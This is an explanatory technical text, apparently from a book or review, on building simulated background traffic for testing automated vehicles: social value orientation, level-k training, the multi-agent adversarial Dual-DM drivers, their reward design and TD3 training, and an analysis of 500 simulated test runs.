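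In *Evolving testing scenario generation and intelligence evaluation for automated vehicles* (2024; preprint 2023), Ma, Jiang and colleagues describe background traffic they built at Tongji University to reflect human social behaviour. The drivers are competitive, cooperative or "mutual", a middle type that Wu and colleagues, from the same group, call neutral. All three types learn with TD3 and a procedure called level-k training, then share the road with the vehicle under test.

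### Social value orientation

The three types resemble positions on a scale from psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) measures how a person weighs a reward to themselves against a reward to someone else, and psychologists often express it as an angle φ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, give a driver the utility

$$g = r_{self}\cos\varphi + r_{other}\sin\varphi$$

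At 0° the driver is egoistic and weighs only its own reward. At 45° it is prosocial and weighs both rewards equally, and at 90° it is altruistic and weighs only the other's reward. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from being better off than the other. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% egoistic.

Suppose a driver in the main lane of a highway will reach the end of a ramp at about the same time as a merging car. The rewards in this table are invented, and the last three columns give the resulting utilities.

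| Action | Own reward | Merging car's reward | Selfish, 0° | Prosocial, 45° | Competitive, −45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up and close the gap | 8 | −2 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Hold speed | 10 | 2 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Slow down and open a gap | 7 | 9 | 7.0 | 11.3 | −1.4 |

The selfish driver holds its speed. The prosocial driver slows down to make room, because it values slowing down at 7 × 0.707 + 9 × 0.707, or about 11.3, and holding speed at only 8.5. Making room lowers the driver's own payoff by 3 and raises the merging car's by 7, so a driver makes room when φ is above about 23°, the angle at which tan φ = 3/7. The competitive driver speeds up, although this lowers its own payoff by 2, because it lowers the merging car's by 4.

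At −90° the formula becomes −*r_other*, which is the first term in the reward that Chen and colleagues gave their lane-change adversaries. A purely hostile driver therefore fits on the same scale, and a competitive driver is halfway between a hostile driver and a selfish one.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the idea by predicting human drivers in 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Modelling the drivers as selfish players who respond to one another cut the error in predicted positions by 5%. Giving each driver the best constant angle cut it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the merge cut it by 25%. In one merge, a driver at first refused to make room, dropped back a few seconds later, and closed the gap again once the other car was in. The angle therefore describes a driver's current behaviour at least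 as much as a lasting personality.

### Level-k training

A driver's best move also depends on what the other driver will do, which depends in turn on what that driver expects. Level-k theory ends this regress by assuming that a level-0 driver follows a simple fixed rule. A level-1 driver makes the best response to level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver does the same for level-1 drivers.

In reinforcement learning, each level becomes a separate training problem. The equation for SUT-in-the-loop training included the SUT's policy μ. Level-k training has the policy one level down in its place:

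$$P_k(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_u \pi_{k-1}(u \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,u)$$

The SUT does not appear, so the finished drivers are the same whichever planner they later test.

*An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined level-k training with social value orientation (SVO) to test cars merging onto a highway.

1. They wrote the level-0 rules. The background car on the highway holds its speed, and the merging car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared until it reaches 28 metres per second. Neither reacts to the other.
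2. They trained a level-1 background driver against the level-0 merging car, and a level-1 merging driver against the level-0 background car.
3. They froze the level-1 merging driver and trained a level-2 background driver against it.

The merging drivers serve only to train the background drivers, and the SUT takes the merging drivers' place in the tests. Wang and colleagues stopped at level 2 because economic experiments suggest that people rarely reason beyond that level.

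A level-1 driver's behaviour depends on the level-0 rule, so a higher level does not mean a more aggressive driver or a harder test. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulator whose level-0 drivers can only hold their speed or brake. Its level-1 drivers are the most aggressive, driving faster and often changing lanes, and its level-2 drivers fall between levels 0 and 1. In Wang and colleagues' merging scenario, the level-0 merging car never gives way, so the level-1 background driver has to adjust.

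The level-2 driver also has an SVO angle ψ, and its reward is

$$r = r_{safe} + r_{own}\cos\psi + r_{merging}\sin\psi$$

The background driver loses reward for accelerating or braking and for leaving the highway's normal speed range. The merging car's reward has similar terms, plus a penalty for dropping below 12 metres per second. The safety term carries a heavy penalty if the cars are within 6 metres of each other at the merge point. The angle does not affect this term, so even a selfish background driver is heavily penalised for a crash.

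During training, the angle is part of the state and stays constant within each run, so one network can drive at any angle from 0° to 90°. Wang and colleagues left out negative angles because they did not consider driving a competitive task. This choice removes the most difficult drivers from the test.

### Testing a merging car

The road is modelled on a highway entrance in Michigan, and the vehicle under test starts 182 metres before the merge point. Each test case sets the background car's starting position, speed and level, plus its angle if it is at level 2. The planners under test were two versions of a rule-based program. As the vehicle under test nears the merge point, the program predicts how close the two cars will be there, assuming that the background car keeps a constant speed. If they will be too close, it stops accelerating.

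Wang and colleagues picked the test cases in batches. After each batch, they used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, to predict the planner's score on untried cases and estimate how uncertain each prediction was. The next batch included both cases with low predicted scores and cases with uncertain predictions. The choice of tests therefore adapted to the planner, although the drivers did not.

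To measure how much of the planner's weakness a set of tests had found, they scaled every setting to run from 0 to 1, drew a ball of radius 0.05 around each case that ended in a collision, and measured the total volume the balls covered. Overlaps count once, so fifty nearly identical crashes add little more volume than one. They estimated the full extent of the failures from 10,000 random cases at levels 0 and 1, and from 20,000 at level 2.

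| Background driver | Planner | 400 random cases | 400 selected cases | Full extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Version 1 | 0.022 | 0.101 | 0.130 |
| Level 1 | Version 2 | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.085 |
| Level 2 | Version 2 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

Selecting the cases revealed 78% of the full extent at level 0 but only 44% at level 2, where 400 random cases produced no collisions. The level-2 figures are not directly comparable with the others because the angle adds a dimension and changes how much space each ball fills. Wang and colleagues could also give the planners particular weaknesses, so these tests assess the search method more than a realistic driving system.

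They then tested the second planner on 800 cases spread over all three levels. Most of its failures came against level-1 drivers. It never hit a level-0 car, as expected from its design, because a level-0 car does exactly what the planner predicts. The planner would therefore have passed a test with only constant-speed traffic.

In one crash, a level-2 background car slowed down to let in the merging car, which the planner controlled. The planner began to accelerate, then coasted, then braked hard, so each car was yielding to the other until they collided. When a level-1 driver controlled the merging car from the same starting positions and speeds, it held back and the same background driver went ahead without trouble. An engineer can act on this failure by making the planner recognise when another car is giving way. An adversary rewarded for causing crashes might expose the same weakness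 by slowing at the wrong moment, but the engineer would then have more reason to attribute the crash to the adversary.

The simulation is very simple. It has two cars, which control only their speeds, and the background car cannot move over to another lane.

### Complexity, similarity and an intelligence score

The Tongji drivers produce longer and busier tests, with many background cars interacting continuously. Ma and colleagues report that this traffic was more complex than any of their baseline scenarios and more than 85% similar to recorded human driving.

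The 2024 percentage could be consistent with large differences in behaviour if it was calculated as in the group's later paper. There, Wu and colleagues compare simulated and recorded driving with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and describe a divergence below 0.15 as more than 85% similarity. Suppose human drivers brake in half of all encounters of some kind, and a simulated driver brakes in 95% of them. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.14, so the two would count as 86% similar.

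Ordinary traffic causes fewer crashes than adversarial drivers do, so a crash count is less informative about the vehicle under test. It also favours a car that waits at the end of a ramp until the road is empty. Ma and colleagues therefore scored the "intelligence" of three SUTs on safety, driving efficiency and interaction utility, which concerns how the vehicle deals with other drivers. Wang and colleagues' test score combines collisions, a safety score and success at the merge.

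Any such total depends on its weights. Suppose a timid planner scores 0.95 for safety and 0.40 on each of the other two measures, while a more assertive one scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 (these numbers are invented). With equal weights, the assertive planner scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.58. If safety counts for 90% and the others for 5% each, the timid planner scores higher, 0.895 to 0.885. A developer would learn more from the three separate scores than from the total, especially since a good efficiency score can hide a rise in near-crashes when the scores are combined.

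### How often ordinary conflict becomes dangerous

A newer system shows how seldom realistic drivers may cause trouble. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *CHARMS*, trained eight kinds of level-2 driver, each favouring either speed or safety and having one of four social orientations. They then adjusted the networks to match HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, by minimising

$$L = D_{KL}(p \parallel y) + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_{pre} \rVert^2$$

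Here *p* is the network's distribution over actions and *y* is a distribution derived from the human driver's behaviour. The second term penalises large changes in the network's weights θ from their values before this stage, θ_pre, so that the driver keeps some of its earlier style. The resulting traffic matched recorded speeds and lane-change distances better than four other kinds of traffic, including level-k drivers without the adjustment.

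Drivers do not always behave as the names of their styles suggest. In the version that favours speed, egoistic drivers averaged 28.9 metres per second, slightly slower than prosocial drivers at 29.8. A tester who wants pushy drivers should therefore check how they drive rather than rely on their reward weights.

For the traffic test, the vehicle under test followed the Intelligent Driver Model through 1,800 runs of 20 seconds, ten hours in total. Its time to collision fell below 3 seconds with a frequency of 0.012 in the *CHARMS* traffic and never in the other four kinds. These events were rare partly because the tested car follows cautiously. But 3 seconds is also a mild threshold, and many of the events counted here would not be near-crashes in other studies. The examples in *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a recent generator that produces both cooperative merges and refusals to yield, also contain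 no collisions.

The Tongji drivers produced more danger than this, but when Wu and colleagues used them as a baseline, 500 runs gave only 145 safety-critical scenarios (crashes and near-crashes), about a third as many as with the group's later adversarial drivers. The simulated road was about 2.4 kilometres long, so the runs covered at most 1,200 kilometres. Although 145 is low for a test, human traffic would produce far fewer over that distance. The tested planner may have caused some of them, but drivers can match recorded behaviour on average and still have far too many accidents.

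Fixed types also leave out some of the behaviour that makes human drivers hard to deal with. *Act to Reason* (2021) argues that a driver with a fixed level cannot adapt to another driver's style during an encounter, as people do, and proposes drivers whose level can change. Modelling the driver on Highway 101 who first refused and then made room would also require an angle that changes. A planner that has encountered only fixed types may do well by classifying each driver early and never revising the classification.

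The strength of these drivers as a test is their variety. A tester can change the mix of types to see whether a planner copes with both courteous and pushy traffic, and the level-2 merge crash shows that courteous traffic can be harder to handle. The drivers are much less suited to finding a failure that needs several awkward moves in a row. Such a sequence can still arise by chance, but no driver gets extra reward for completing it, so training doesn't make it more common.

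## Dual-DM: how several background cars learn to restrict the vehicle under test

The social drivers corner the vehicle under test only by chance, because they get no reward for it. In their dual-modal driver model (Dual-DM), Wu and colleagues start with a car that drives normally and add a reward for reducing the space around the vehicle under test. Background cars close to that vehicle share the reward, and none of them is rewarded for a crash.

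The model has two modes. Far from the vehicle under test, a Dual-DM car tries to make progress like any other driver. Inside a zone around the vehicle, it drives adversarially. The zone extends 22.5 metres ahead of the vehicle and 22.5 metres behind it, and covers the vehicle's own lane and two lanes on each side. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers 22.5 metres in 0.8 seconds, so the adversarial driving happens at close range.

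Cars in the zone try to block the road ahead of the vehicle under test and the gaps it could use to change lane. One car might stay alongside on the right while another overtakes on the left and moves in front. The vehicle under test can usually still brake, but a careless lane change will cause a collision. Wu and colleagues argue that a gradual squeeze leaves the vehicle under test time to react, so a crash is more likely to come from its own planning. They also argue that a single car can attack in only a few ways, which limits the variety of tests.

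In Chen and colleagues' lane-change test, one policy controlled three background cars together and worked only in encounters with exactly three. In Dual-DM, each background car makes its own decisions, so the number of cars taking part can change from moment to moment.

### From normal to adversarial driving

The first training stage teaches normal driving with the level-k scheme the group used for its social drivers, but without the social rewards. One car learns among 12 others, first at level 1 and then at level 2. The simulator picks the maximum speed at random from 90, 100, 110 and 120 km/h.

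The second stage puts 12 copies of the level-2 driver on the road with one SUT, and all 12 keep learning while the SUT stays frozen. The SUT is a Stackelberg planner, which treats an encounter as a game where a leader acts first and a follower picks its best response. Wu and colleagues took this planner from research on intersections without traffic signals, and a tester can replace it with another.

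During this stage the cars drive in and out of the zone, so the training data contain both kinds of driving. Cars outside the zone earn the same rewards as in the first stage. This matters because a neural network trained only on a new task often gets worse at the old one. In all the training runs, the average reward levelled off after about 60,000 of 90,000 rounds. It ended slightly higher in the adversarial stage, but that stage has an extra source of reward, so the difference doesn't measure how well the cars attack.

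### What each car takes in and what it can do

Each car receives a grid of its surroundings that covers 100 metres ahead, 20 metres behind and five lanes. Each cell is 5 metres long and one lane (3.5 metres) wide. The grid therefore has 5 columns and 25 rows, 24 for the surroundings and one for the car's own position. Each cell has five values, so the network takes in 25 × 5 × 5 = 625 numbers.

| Layer | Value in a cell that contains another vehicle |
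|---|---|
| Occupancy | 1 |
| Speed along the road | Difference from the car's own speed |
| Sideways speed | Difference from the car's own |
| Heading | Difference from the car's own |
| Marker | 1 if it is the vehicle under test and the observing car is in the zone, otherwise 0 |

Empty cells contain zeros in every layer. Suppose the vehicle under test is 12 metres ahead of the observing car in the next lane to the right, driving straight and 3 metres per second slower. Its cell then holds 1, −3, 0, 0 and 1. If the observing car drops back to 25 metres, it leaves the zone and the last number becomes 0, so it can no longer distinguish the vehicle under test from other cars.

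The marker layer switches the driving mode. Setting it to zero outside the zone also leaves distant cars with no direct way to identify the vehicle under test. If they could recognise it, they might learn to chase it to collect the cooperative reward, because reinforcement learning counts future rewards.

The grid's five layers also omit the car's own speed. They don't mark the edge of the road either, so an empty lane and the ground beyond the road both appear as zeros. The grid shows only a single moment, although the sideways speeds and headings give some warning that a neighbouring car is changing lane.

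The actor outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. The first controls the pedals, so 0.4 means 40% throttle and −0.4 means 40% brake. The second selects a lane. A value above 0.5 starts a change to the left, a value below −0.5 starts one to the right, and anything between keeps the car in its lane. A conventional controller then steers towards the centre of the chosen lane. Because the network does not steer directly, it cannot swerve suddenly within its lane, but it can still start a lane change at a dangerous moment.

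### The reward for normal driving

Each car has an individual reward in both modes:

$$r_{ind} = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the car collides or leaves the road} \\ r_{cf} + r_{lc} + r_{rv} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The car-following term *r_cf* depends on the distance *d* to the car in front:

$$r_d = -\frac{(d-15)^2}{8000}, \qquad r_{cf} = r_d^{after} + 10\,(r_d^{after} - r_d^{before})$$

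The best distance is 15 metres, and the car-following reward also includes a bonus for getting closer to it. If the distance falls from 25 to 23 metres, *r_d* rises from −0.0125 to −0.008. The car-following reward is then −0.008 + 10 × 0.0045, or 0.037.

At 100 kilometres per hour, 15 metres is a headway of 0.54 seconds. The 2-second headway intended by Kuutti and colleagues would be about 56 metres at that speed. So even the normal mode encourages cars to follow very closely on a fast road.

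The lane-change term *r_lc* compares the free distance ahead in the new lane with that in the present one:

$$r_{lc} = \pm\left(\frac{d_{new} - d_{present}}{3000}\right)^2 - 0.1$$

The sign is positive if the new lane has more room, and the fixed penalty of 0.1 discourages pointless lane changes. As printed, the formula discourages nearly all lane changes, since 100 metres of extra room adds only 0.001. Wu and colleagues' other distance terms square the distance before dividing. If the same was intended here, 100 metres would add 3.3, and a little over 17 metres of extra room would outweigh the penalty, which seems more plausible for a driver meant to overtake.

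The last term, *r_rv*, deducts 0.3 for breaking any of five constraints:

1. A car in the leftmost lane must not change lane to the left.
2. A car in the rightmost lane must not change lane to the right.
3. A car must not move left if another vehicle in that lane is within 10 metres ahead or behind.
4. The same limit applies to moving right.
5. A car on the main road must not turn onto a merging ramp.

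Constraints 3 and 4 are meant to prevent abrupt cut-ins that hit the vehicle under test. Wu and colleagues call these moves prohibited but enforce the rules only through the reward, so a car can still learn to break a rule when it expects to gain more than 0.3 in reward by doing so.

### The reward for taking away space

Cars in the zone also share a cooperative reward, which measures how much space the vehicle under test lost during the last step. Let *m* be the distance along the road from that vehicle to the nearest car in a side lane, whether ahead or behind, and let *f* be the distance to the car ahead in its own lane. Then

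$$r_{side} = \frac{m_{before}^2 - m_{after}^2}{400}, \qquad r_{front} = \frac{f_{before}^2 - f_{after}^2}{4000}$$

The cooperative reward *r_coop* is the sum of the left, right and front terms. With *n* background cars in the zone, each receives

$$r_i = r_{ind} + \frac{r_{coop}}{n}$$

The following example uses an unrealistically long step to keep the numbers readable. Car A is ahead of the vehicle under test in the left lane, and car B is behind it in the right lane. Car C is ahead in the vehicle's own lane, outside the zone.

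| | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, left lane | 20 m | 18 m | (400 − 324)/400 = 0.19 |
| Car B, right lane | 12 m | 12 m | 0 |
| Car C, ahead | 30 m | 28 m | (900 − 784)/4000 = 0.029 |
| Total | | | 0.219 |

Cars A and B each receive half the total, about 0.11. If car A's distance to the car in front has also fallen from 25 to 23 metres, its car-following term adds 0.037, so it receives about 0.147 in all. Outside the zone, it would have received only the 0.037.

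Because of the two divisors, a metre taken from a side lane adds ten times as much reward as a metre taken in front at the same distance. A second car in the same side lane adds nothing unless it is closer than the first, so the reward favours spreading out, with one car on each side and one in front. Space behind the vehicle under test does not count. Holding a gap steady adds no reward, and letting it reopen subtracts as much as closing it added.

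Suppose a car in the right lane, 12 metres ahead of the vehicle under test, moves in front of it, reducing the free road ahead from 40 metres to 12. The front term is (1600 − 144)/4000, or 0.36. If the next car in the right lane is 25 metres away, the vehicle has regained space on that side. The right term is then (144 − 625)/400, or −1.20, so the cut-in loses reward overall. If another car is already 12 metres behind in the right lane, the right term is 0 and the cars share the full 0.36. The reward therefore encourages one car to cut in when another is blocking the side lane, although no term is specific to this manoeuvre. The size of the loss for a lone car depends on the distance used for an empty lane, which Wu and colleagues do not specify.

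### One actor and one critic for twelve cars

Training several learners in the same environment is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. For any one car, the other 11 are part of the environment, and they change as they learn. A move that works early in training because a neighbour still leaves room may fail once that neighbour has learned to close the gap.

Treating all 12 cars as a single learner would avoid this problem but create a larger one, because even if each car had only nine possible actions, there would be 9¹², or about 282 billion, combinations. Letting each car learn separately is much simpler, but each then has to cope with neighbours whose behaviour keeps changing.

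Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the most common compromise. During training, the program may use information that no single agent would have later. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Nobody has formally defined the approach, according to Amato, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its usual form:

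$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i), \qquad Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

Agent *i*'s actor selects an action *a_i* from its own observation *o_i*. The critic uses the full state *s* and the actions of all *N* agents to estimate the return. Only the actor drives after training, so the critic's extra information is no longer needed.

In the conventional version that Wu and colleagues describe, the agents share a critic and a cooperative reward, but each trains its own actor on its own experience. Exploring many traffic situations this way takes a long time. Dual-DM uses one actor and one critic for all 12 cars, so every car's experience helps train the same driver. Chu and Ye (2017) write in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that sharing parameters among *N* agents makes learning nearly *N* times faster, takes nearly *N* times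 less memory for the networks, and provides more varied training examples.

Sharing also affects how old the training data are. Dual-DM stores up to 40,000 past steps. If all 12 cars add a record at each moment, these cover only about the last 3,300 moments of traffic, so most of the data come from recent versions of the other cars.

The drawback is that agents with the same network cannot learn different policies, as Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Designers usually get around this by adding an identifier for each agent to its observations. Dual-DM's marker works similarly, but it identifies a driving mode instead of a particular car. Any car can block a side lane or cut in, depending on its position, which suits traffic in which cars keep entering and leaving the zone. *Scaling Multi-Agent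 Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) offers a middle course, in which similar agents share a network and each group has its own.

A shared critic also needs similar agents. Chu and Ye consider one valid if all agents receive the same reward, or if any two could swap places without affecting the rest. Dual-DM cars have different individual rewards, but they are nearly interchangeable. They differ in their dynamics, because the simulator gives each car those of one of three models (an Audi A2, a Dodge Challenger or a Lincoln MKZ), and the grid does not show which. In one of Chu and Ye's tests, where simulated walkers carrying a package together met neither condition, the version with a fully shared actor and critic did poorly.

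Wu and colleagues do not state what input their critic receives. If it receives only one car's grid, part of the cooperative reward will appear random. For example, the grid of a car two lanes to the left of the vehicle under test ends at that vehicle's lane and leaves out everything to the right of it. A critic with the full state would avoid this problem but might not produce better drivers. Amato reports that centralised critics often perform about as well as separate ones and sometimes worse, because information about many agents makes the updates noisier.

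### How TD3 updates the driver

Both stages use TD3, the actor-critic algorithm that the social drivers also use. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3 to stop critics from overestimating returns. A critic's estimates always contain errors, and the actor moves towards the actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to select actions whose returns the critic overestimates. The critic then bases its next estimates on these inflated ones, which spreads the errors.

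TD3 trains two critics towards a common target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_i\big(s', \bar{\pi}(s') + \varepsilon\big)$$

The bars mark target networks, which are slowly changing copies of the critics and the actor that keep the target from jumping after every update. Suppose car A earns 0.147, and the two critics estimate the return from the next state as 1.0 and 0.8. Dual-DM uses the lower estimate and a discount factor of 0.9, so the target is 0.147 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.867. The lower estimate may be too low, but underestimating does less harm than overestimating because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so the error spreads less easily.

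The small random number ε changes the next action slightly, which makes the critics give similar values to similar actions and prevents the actor from exploiting a narrow spike in the estimates. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, once for every two critic updates in the original experiments, so that the critics' estimates can improve before each actor update.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested these parts on simulated robots. Removing the minimum over two critics cut the average return by 80% for a four-legged robot and by almost half for two other robots, but raised it slightly for another.

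Wu and colleagues train on batches of 10 stored steps instead of the 100 in Fujimoto and colleagues' original settings, so each update is noisier. They also move the target networks 9.5% of the way to the current networks at each update, compared with 0.5% in the original, so half of an old target network is replaced after about 7 updates instead of about 138. Fujimoto and colleagues found that fast-changing targets can make the estimates diverge while the actor is learning. Dual-DM's reward curves did level off, so training did not collapse, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether larger batches and slower target updates would have produced a more capable adversary.

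### Dividing the credit

In the worked step, car B earned 0.11 for holding its position. Car C may have caused part of the squeeze by slowing down, but it was outside the zone and earned nothing. Or perhaps neither A nor C slowed, and the vehicle under test sped up. The formula gives the same reward in each case.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent deserves the reward for a joint result. Dual-DM's equal shares are easy to calculate, and they reward a car for helping its neighbours. A car that covers a side lane gains when this lets another car cut in. But a car that contributes nothing receives the same share as one that contributes everything, so training needs many examples to separate useful moves from lucky ones. Each share also shrinks as more cars enter the zone, while the individual rewards stay the same size. A car with two partners therefore has less reason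 to attack than a car on its own.

A more exact method compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Amato describes an algorithm called COMA that does this with the critic:

$$A_i = Q(h, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(h, a_i', a_{-i})$$

Agent *i*'s credit is the first term minus the second. The first term is the estimated return from the actions all the agents took, given their past observations *h*. The second averages that estimate over every action agent *i* could have taken, with the other agents' actions, *a₋ᵢ*, unchanged.

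Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, make the comparison by rerunning the scene. Their traffic model can control each background car in an ordinary or attacking role. To measure one attacker's contribution, they switch it to the ordinary role and see how much the tested planner's score improves in the rerun. In the worked step, car A's credit would be 0.19 if ordinary driving by A would have left the left-hand gap at 20 metres. Car B's credit would be 0 if B would have held the same position in the ordinary role.

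This method can also give too little credit. If two cars block the same lane, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero. Nie and colleagues therefore add a second term that compares the scene with all attackers against the scene with none. Their combined reward lowered the planner's worst results much further than giving every attacker the same reward, and the cars' paths stayed closer to realistic driving. Computing it requires extra simulation for every attacker. Wu and colleagues could try something similar by rerunning the scene with one car's marker layer set to zero, which should make that car drive normally.

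### Why ramming does not pay

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained a highway adversary with TD3. Its reward was 1 if only the tested car crashed, 0.5 if both cars crashed and −1 if only the adversary crashed. If the adversary can reliably ram the tested car and crash both, it should do so unless an attack that crashes only the tested car works more than half the time.

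Dual-DM deducts 3 from a background car's reward for a collision, far more than the cooperative reward can offset. Closing the last 5 metres to the vehicle under test earns at most 25/400, or about 0.06. Wu and colleagues' text refers to collisions that the driver model causes, but the formula deducts 3 for any collision. Taken literally, it penalises a background car even when the vehicle under test drives into it. The background cars then learn to avoid the crashes that testers are looking for, and a crash happens when the vehicle under test makes a mistake that those cars cannot escape in time.

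Once Wachi's adversary drove well, it rarely had a failure to learn from. Dual-DM avoids this because its cars get a reward whenever the space shrinks, whether or not anything dangerous follows. But space is only a stand-in for danger. A planner that brakes gently and lets the other cars pass may never come close to a crash, even though the cars get a high reward for surrounding it.

The discount factor also weakens the crash penalty. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so if the cars choose an action at every step, a crash one second ahead counts as 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, and a crash two seconds ahead as only 0.36. A lone car could earn about that much by narrowing a side gap from 12 metres to 2. It might therefore take a risk that it would avoid if later penalties had more weight, and react too late to prevent the crash. The discounting also gives the cars little reason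 to prepare a trap many seconds in advance, unless each step towards it already takes some space from the vehicle under test.

### The edge of the zone

The fixed boundary keeps most of the traffic normal, since only the few cars near the vehicle under test drive adversarially at any moment. But it also makes cars change behaviour abruptly. A car in the next lane drives normally at 23 metres and adversarially at 22, and its reward changes just as suddenly, even though the situation on the road is almost the same.

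The zone is short for a motorway. A car braking from 100 kilometres per hour at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, more than twice as far as the zone extends ahead. A driver 60 metres ahead who slows down and provokes a hurried lane change could expose a serious weakness, but Dual-DM gives that driver no reason to do so. A longer zone would allow such attacks, but more cars would then drive adversarially and share the same reward.

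Dual-DM chooses attackers by distance, so every car that enters the zone becomes an adversary, whether or not it would strengthen the attack. Nie and colleagues instead simulate the scene with ordinary traffic first and score each car on how threatening and how realistic an attack from it would be. One car becomes the attacker, and a second joins only if the program predicts that it will strengthen the attack. In their tests, always using two attackers could put more pressure on the planner but made the traffic less realistic.

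### A new planner needs new training

Only the second, adversarial training stage involves the SUT, so to test another planner, a tester can keep the level-2 driver and repeat only that stage. Some of what the cars learn should carry over to other planners even without retraining, because filling the gaps around a vehicle restricts almost any planner.

Wu and colleagues tested Dual-DM only against the planner it had trained with, so their experiments do not measure how much of its effect carries over to other planners. Nie and colleagues' results with a different kind of adversary give some indication. They trained it against a planner called Plan-R1, then tested it against Plan-R1 and other planners on a driving benchmark scored out of 100. Plan-R1 scored 4.15 points lower than in ordinary simulated traffic. Five planners not used in training scored 1.25 to 3.03 points lower, with an average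 drop of 2.4.

A developer comparing two versions of a planner could therefore run both against the same background cars with their policies frozen, then retrain those cars against the newer version.

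## Dual-DM: what its 500 test runs show

The vehicle under test crashed in 206 of 500 simulated runs when surrounded by trained Dual-DM cars, compared with 104 runs among the group's earlier social drivers and 62 among rule-based ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that Dual-DM produces dangerous situations much more efficiently than the other two, without making the traffic less realistic. The counts support the efficiency claim, at least for this one planner. The evidence for realism is weaker, and the experiment does not separate the effect of cooperation from that of simply having hostile drivers.

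### The runs and the counts

Wu and colleagues ran the tests in the CARLA simulator, which Cai and colleagues also used. The road was a four-lane highway about 2.4 kilometres long, with straights, curves and an on-ramp. The vehicle under test shared it with 15 background cars, three more than in training. The system under test was the same Stackelberg planner that the background cars had trained against. A run ended when the vehicle under test reached the end of the road or hit a background car, or when two background cars hit each other.

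The 500 runs were then repeated with two other driver models, neither of which is designed to cause trouble. The Nilsson model uses rules to check whether a lane change is feasible, then picks a gap and a moment for it. The other model used social drivers, of which 30% were cooperative, 30% neutral and 40% competitive.

Wu and colleagues counted a TTC below 0.5 seconds as a near-crash. They saved the 3.5 seconds before each crash or near-crash as one safety-critical scenario.

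| Background drivers | Crashes | Near-crashes | Total | Efficiency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | 62 | 67 | 129 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Social | 104 | 41 | 145 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Dual-DM | 206 | 223 | 429 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Half a second is a strict threshold. A gap closing at *v* metres per second is 0.5*v* metres long when it reaches that threshold, so avoiding contact requires braking at *v*² / (2 × 0.5*v*) = *v* metres per second squared. A car closing at 8 metres per second would have to brake immediately at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road. These near-crashes are therefore far more serious than the 3-second events counted in the *CHARMS* traffic.

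The vehicle under test can crash only once per run, so the crash rates are 41%, 21% and 12%. Differences that large over 500 runs are very unlikely to be due to chance. But Wu and colleagues report results for only one trained Dual-DM network. Kuutti and colleagues found that separate training runs produced different attacks, so a second Dual-DM network might do noticeably better or worse.

Dual-DM reduced the planner's safety margins more than it added crashes. Compared with the social drivers, it doubled the crashes and multiplied the near-crashes by more than five. The adversary built by Nie and colleagues had a similar effect on the planner Plan-R1, whose benchmark score for time-to-collision fell from 79.4 to 73.2 while its collision score fell only from 89.2 to 88.2.

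### What the efficiency score leaves out

Efficiency is the number of safety-critical scenarios *n* divided by the number of runs *N*, with a cap at 1:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{n}{N},\, 1\right)$$

For Dual-DM this is 429/500, or 0.86. The "+195%" in Wu and colleagues' abstract is the gain over the social drivers. The gain over the Nilsson drivers is about 233%.

A car can recover from a near-crash and then crash later in the same run, so the score is not the share of runs in which something dangerous happened. The cap exists because *n* can exceed *N*. The 429 scenarios could in principle come from as few as 206 runs. Wu and colleagues do not report how many runs ended because two background cars hit each other. A tester learns nothing about the SUT from those runs, and a high number of them would suggest that the background cars drive badly.

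The efficiency score also leaves out training, and the adversarial stage took 90,000 rounds. If a training round is comparable to a test run, the social drivers would have produced about 26,000 safety-critical scenarios in 90,000 runs, and Dual-DM would need about 46,000 further test runs to catch up. The extra training may still be worthwhile if Dual-DM's scenarios are more informative, but the efficiency score doesn't measure that.

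The planner is also very easy to crash. Among the Nilsson drivers, it crashed 62 times in at most 1,200 kilometres, or at least once every 19 kilometres on average. Its developer would see plenty of failures in ordinary traffic. Adversarial training should matter most for a planner that almost never fails in ordinary traffic, and the gain for such a planner could be larger or smaller than the threefold gain here.

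### How much of the gain comes from cooperation

Wu and colleagues credit the improvement to several cars acting together, although the zone usually contained only one of them. In 414 of the 429 scenarios, the cars in the zone earned a positive cooperative reward, which means the space around the vehicle under test shrank.

| Background cars taking part | Scenarios | Share | Position patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
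| 1 | 267 | 64.49% | not counted |
| 2 | 127 | 30.68% | 23 |
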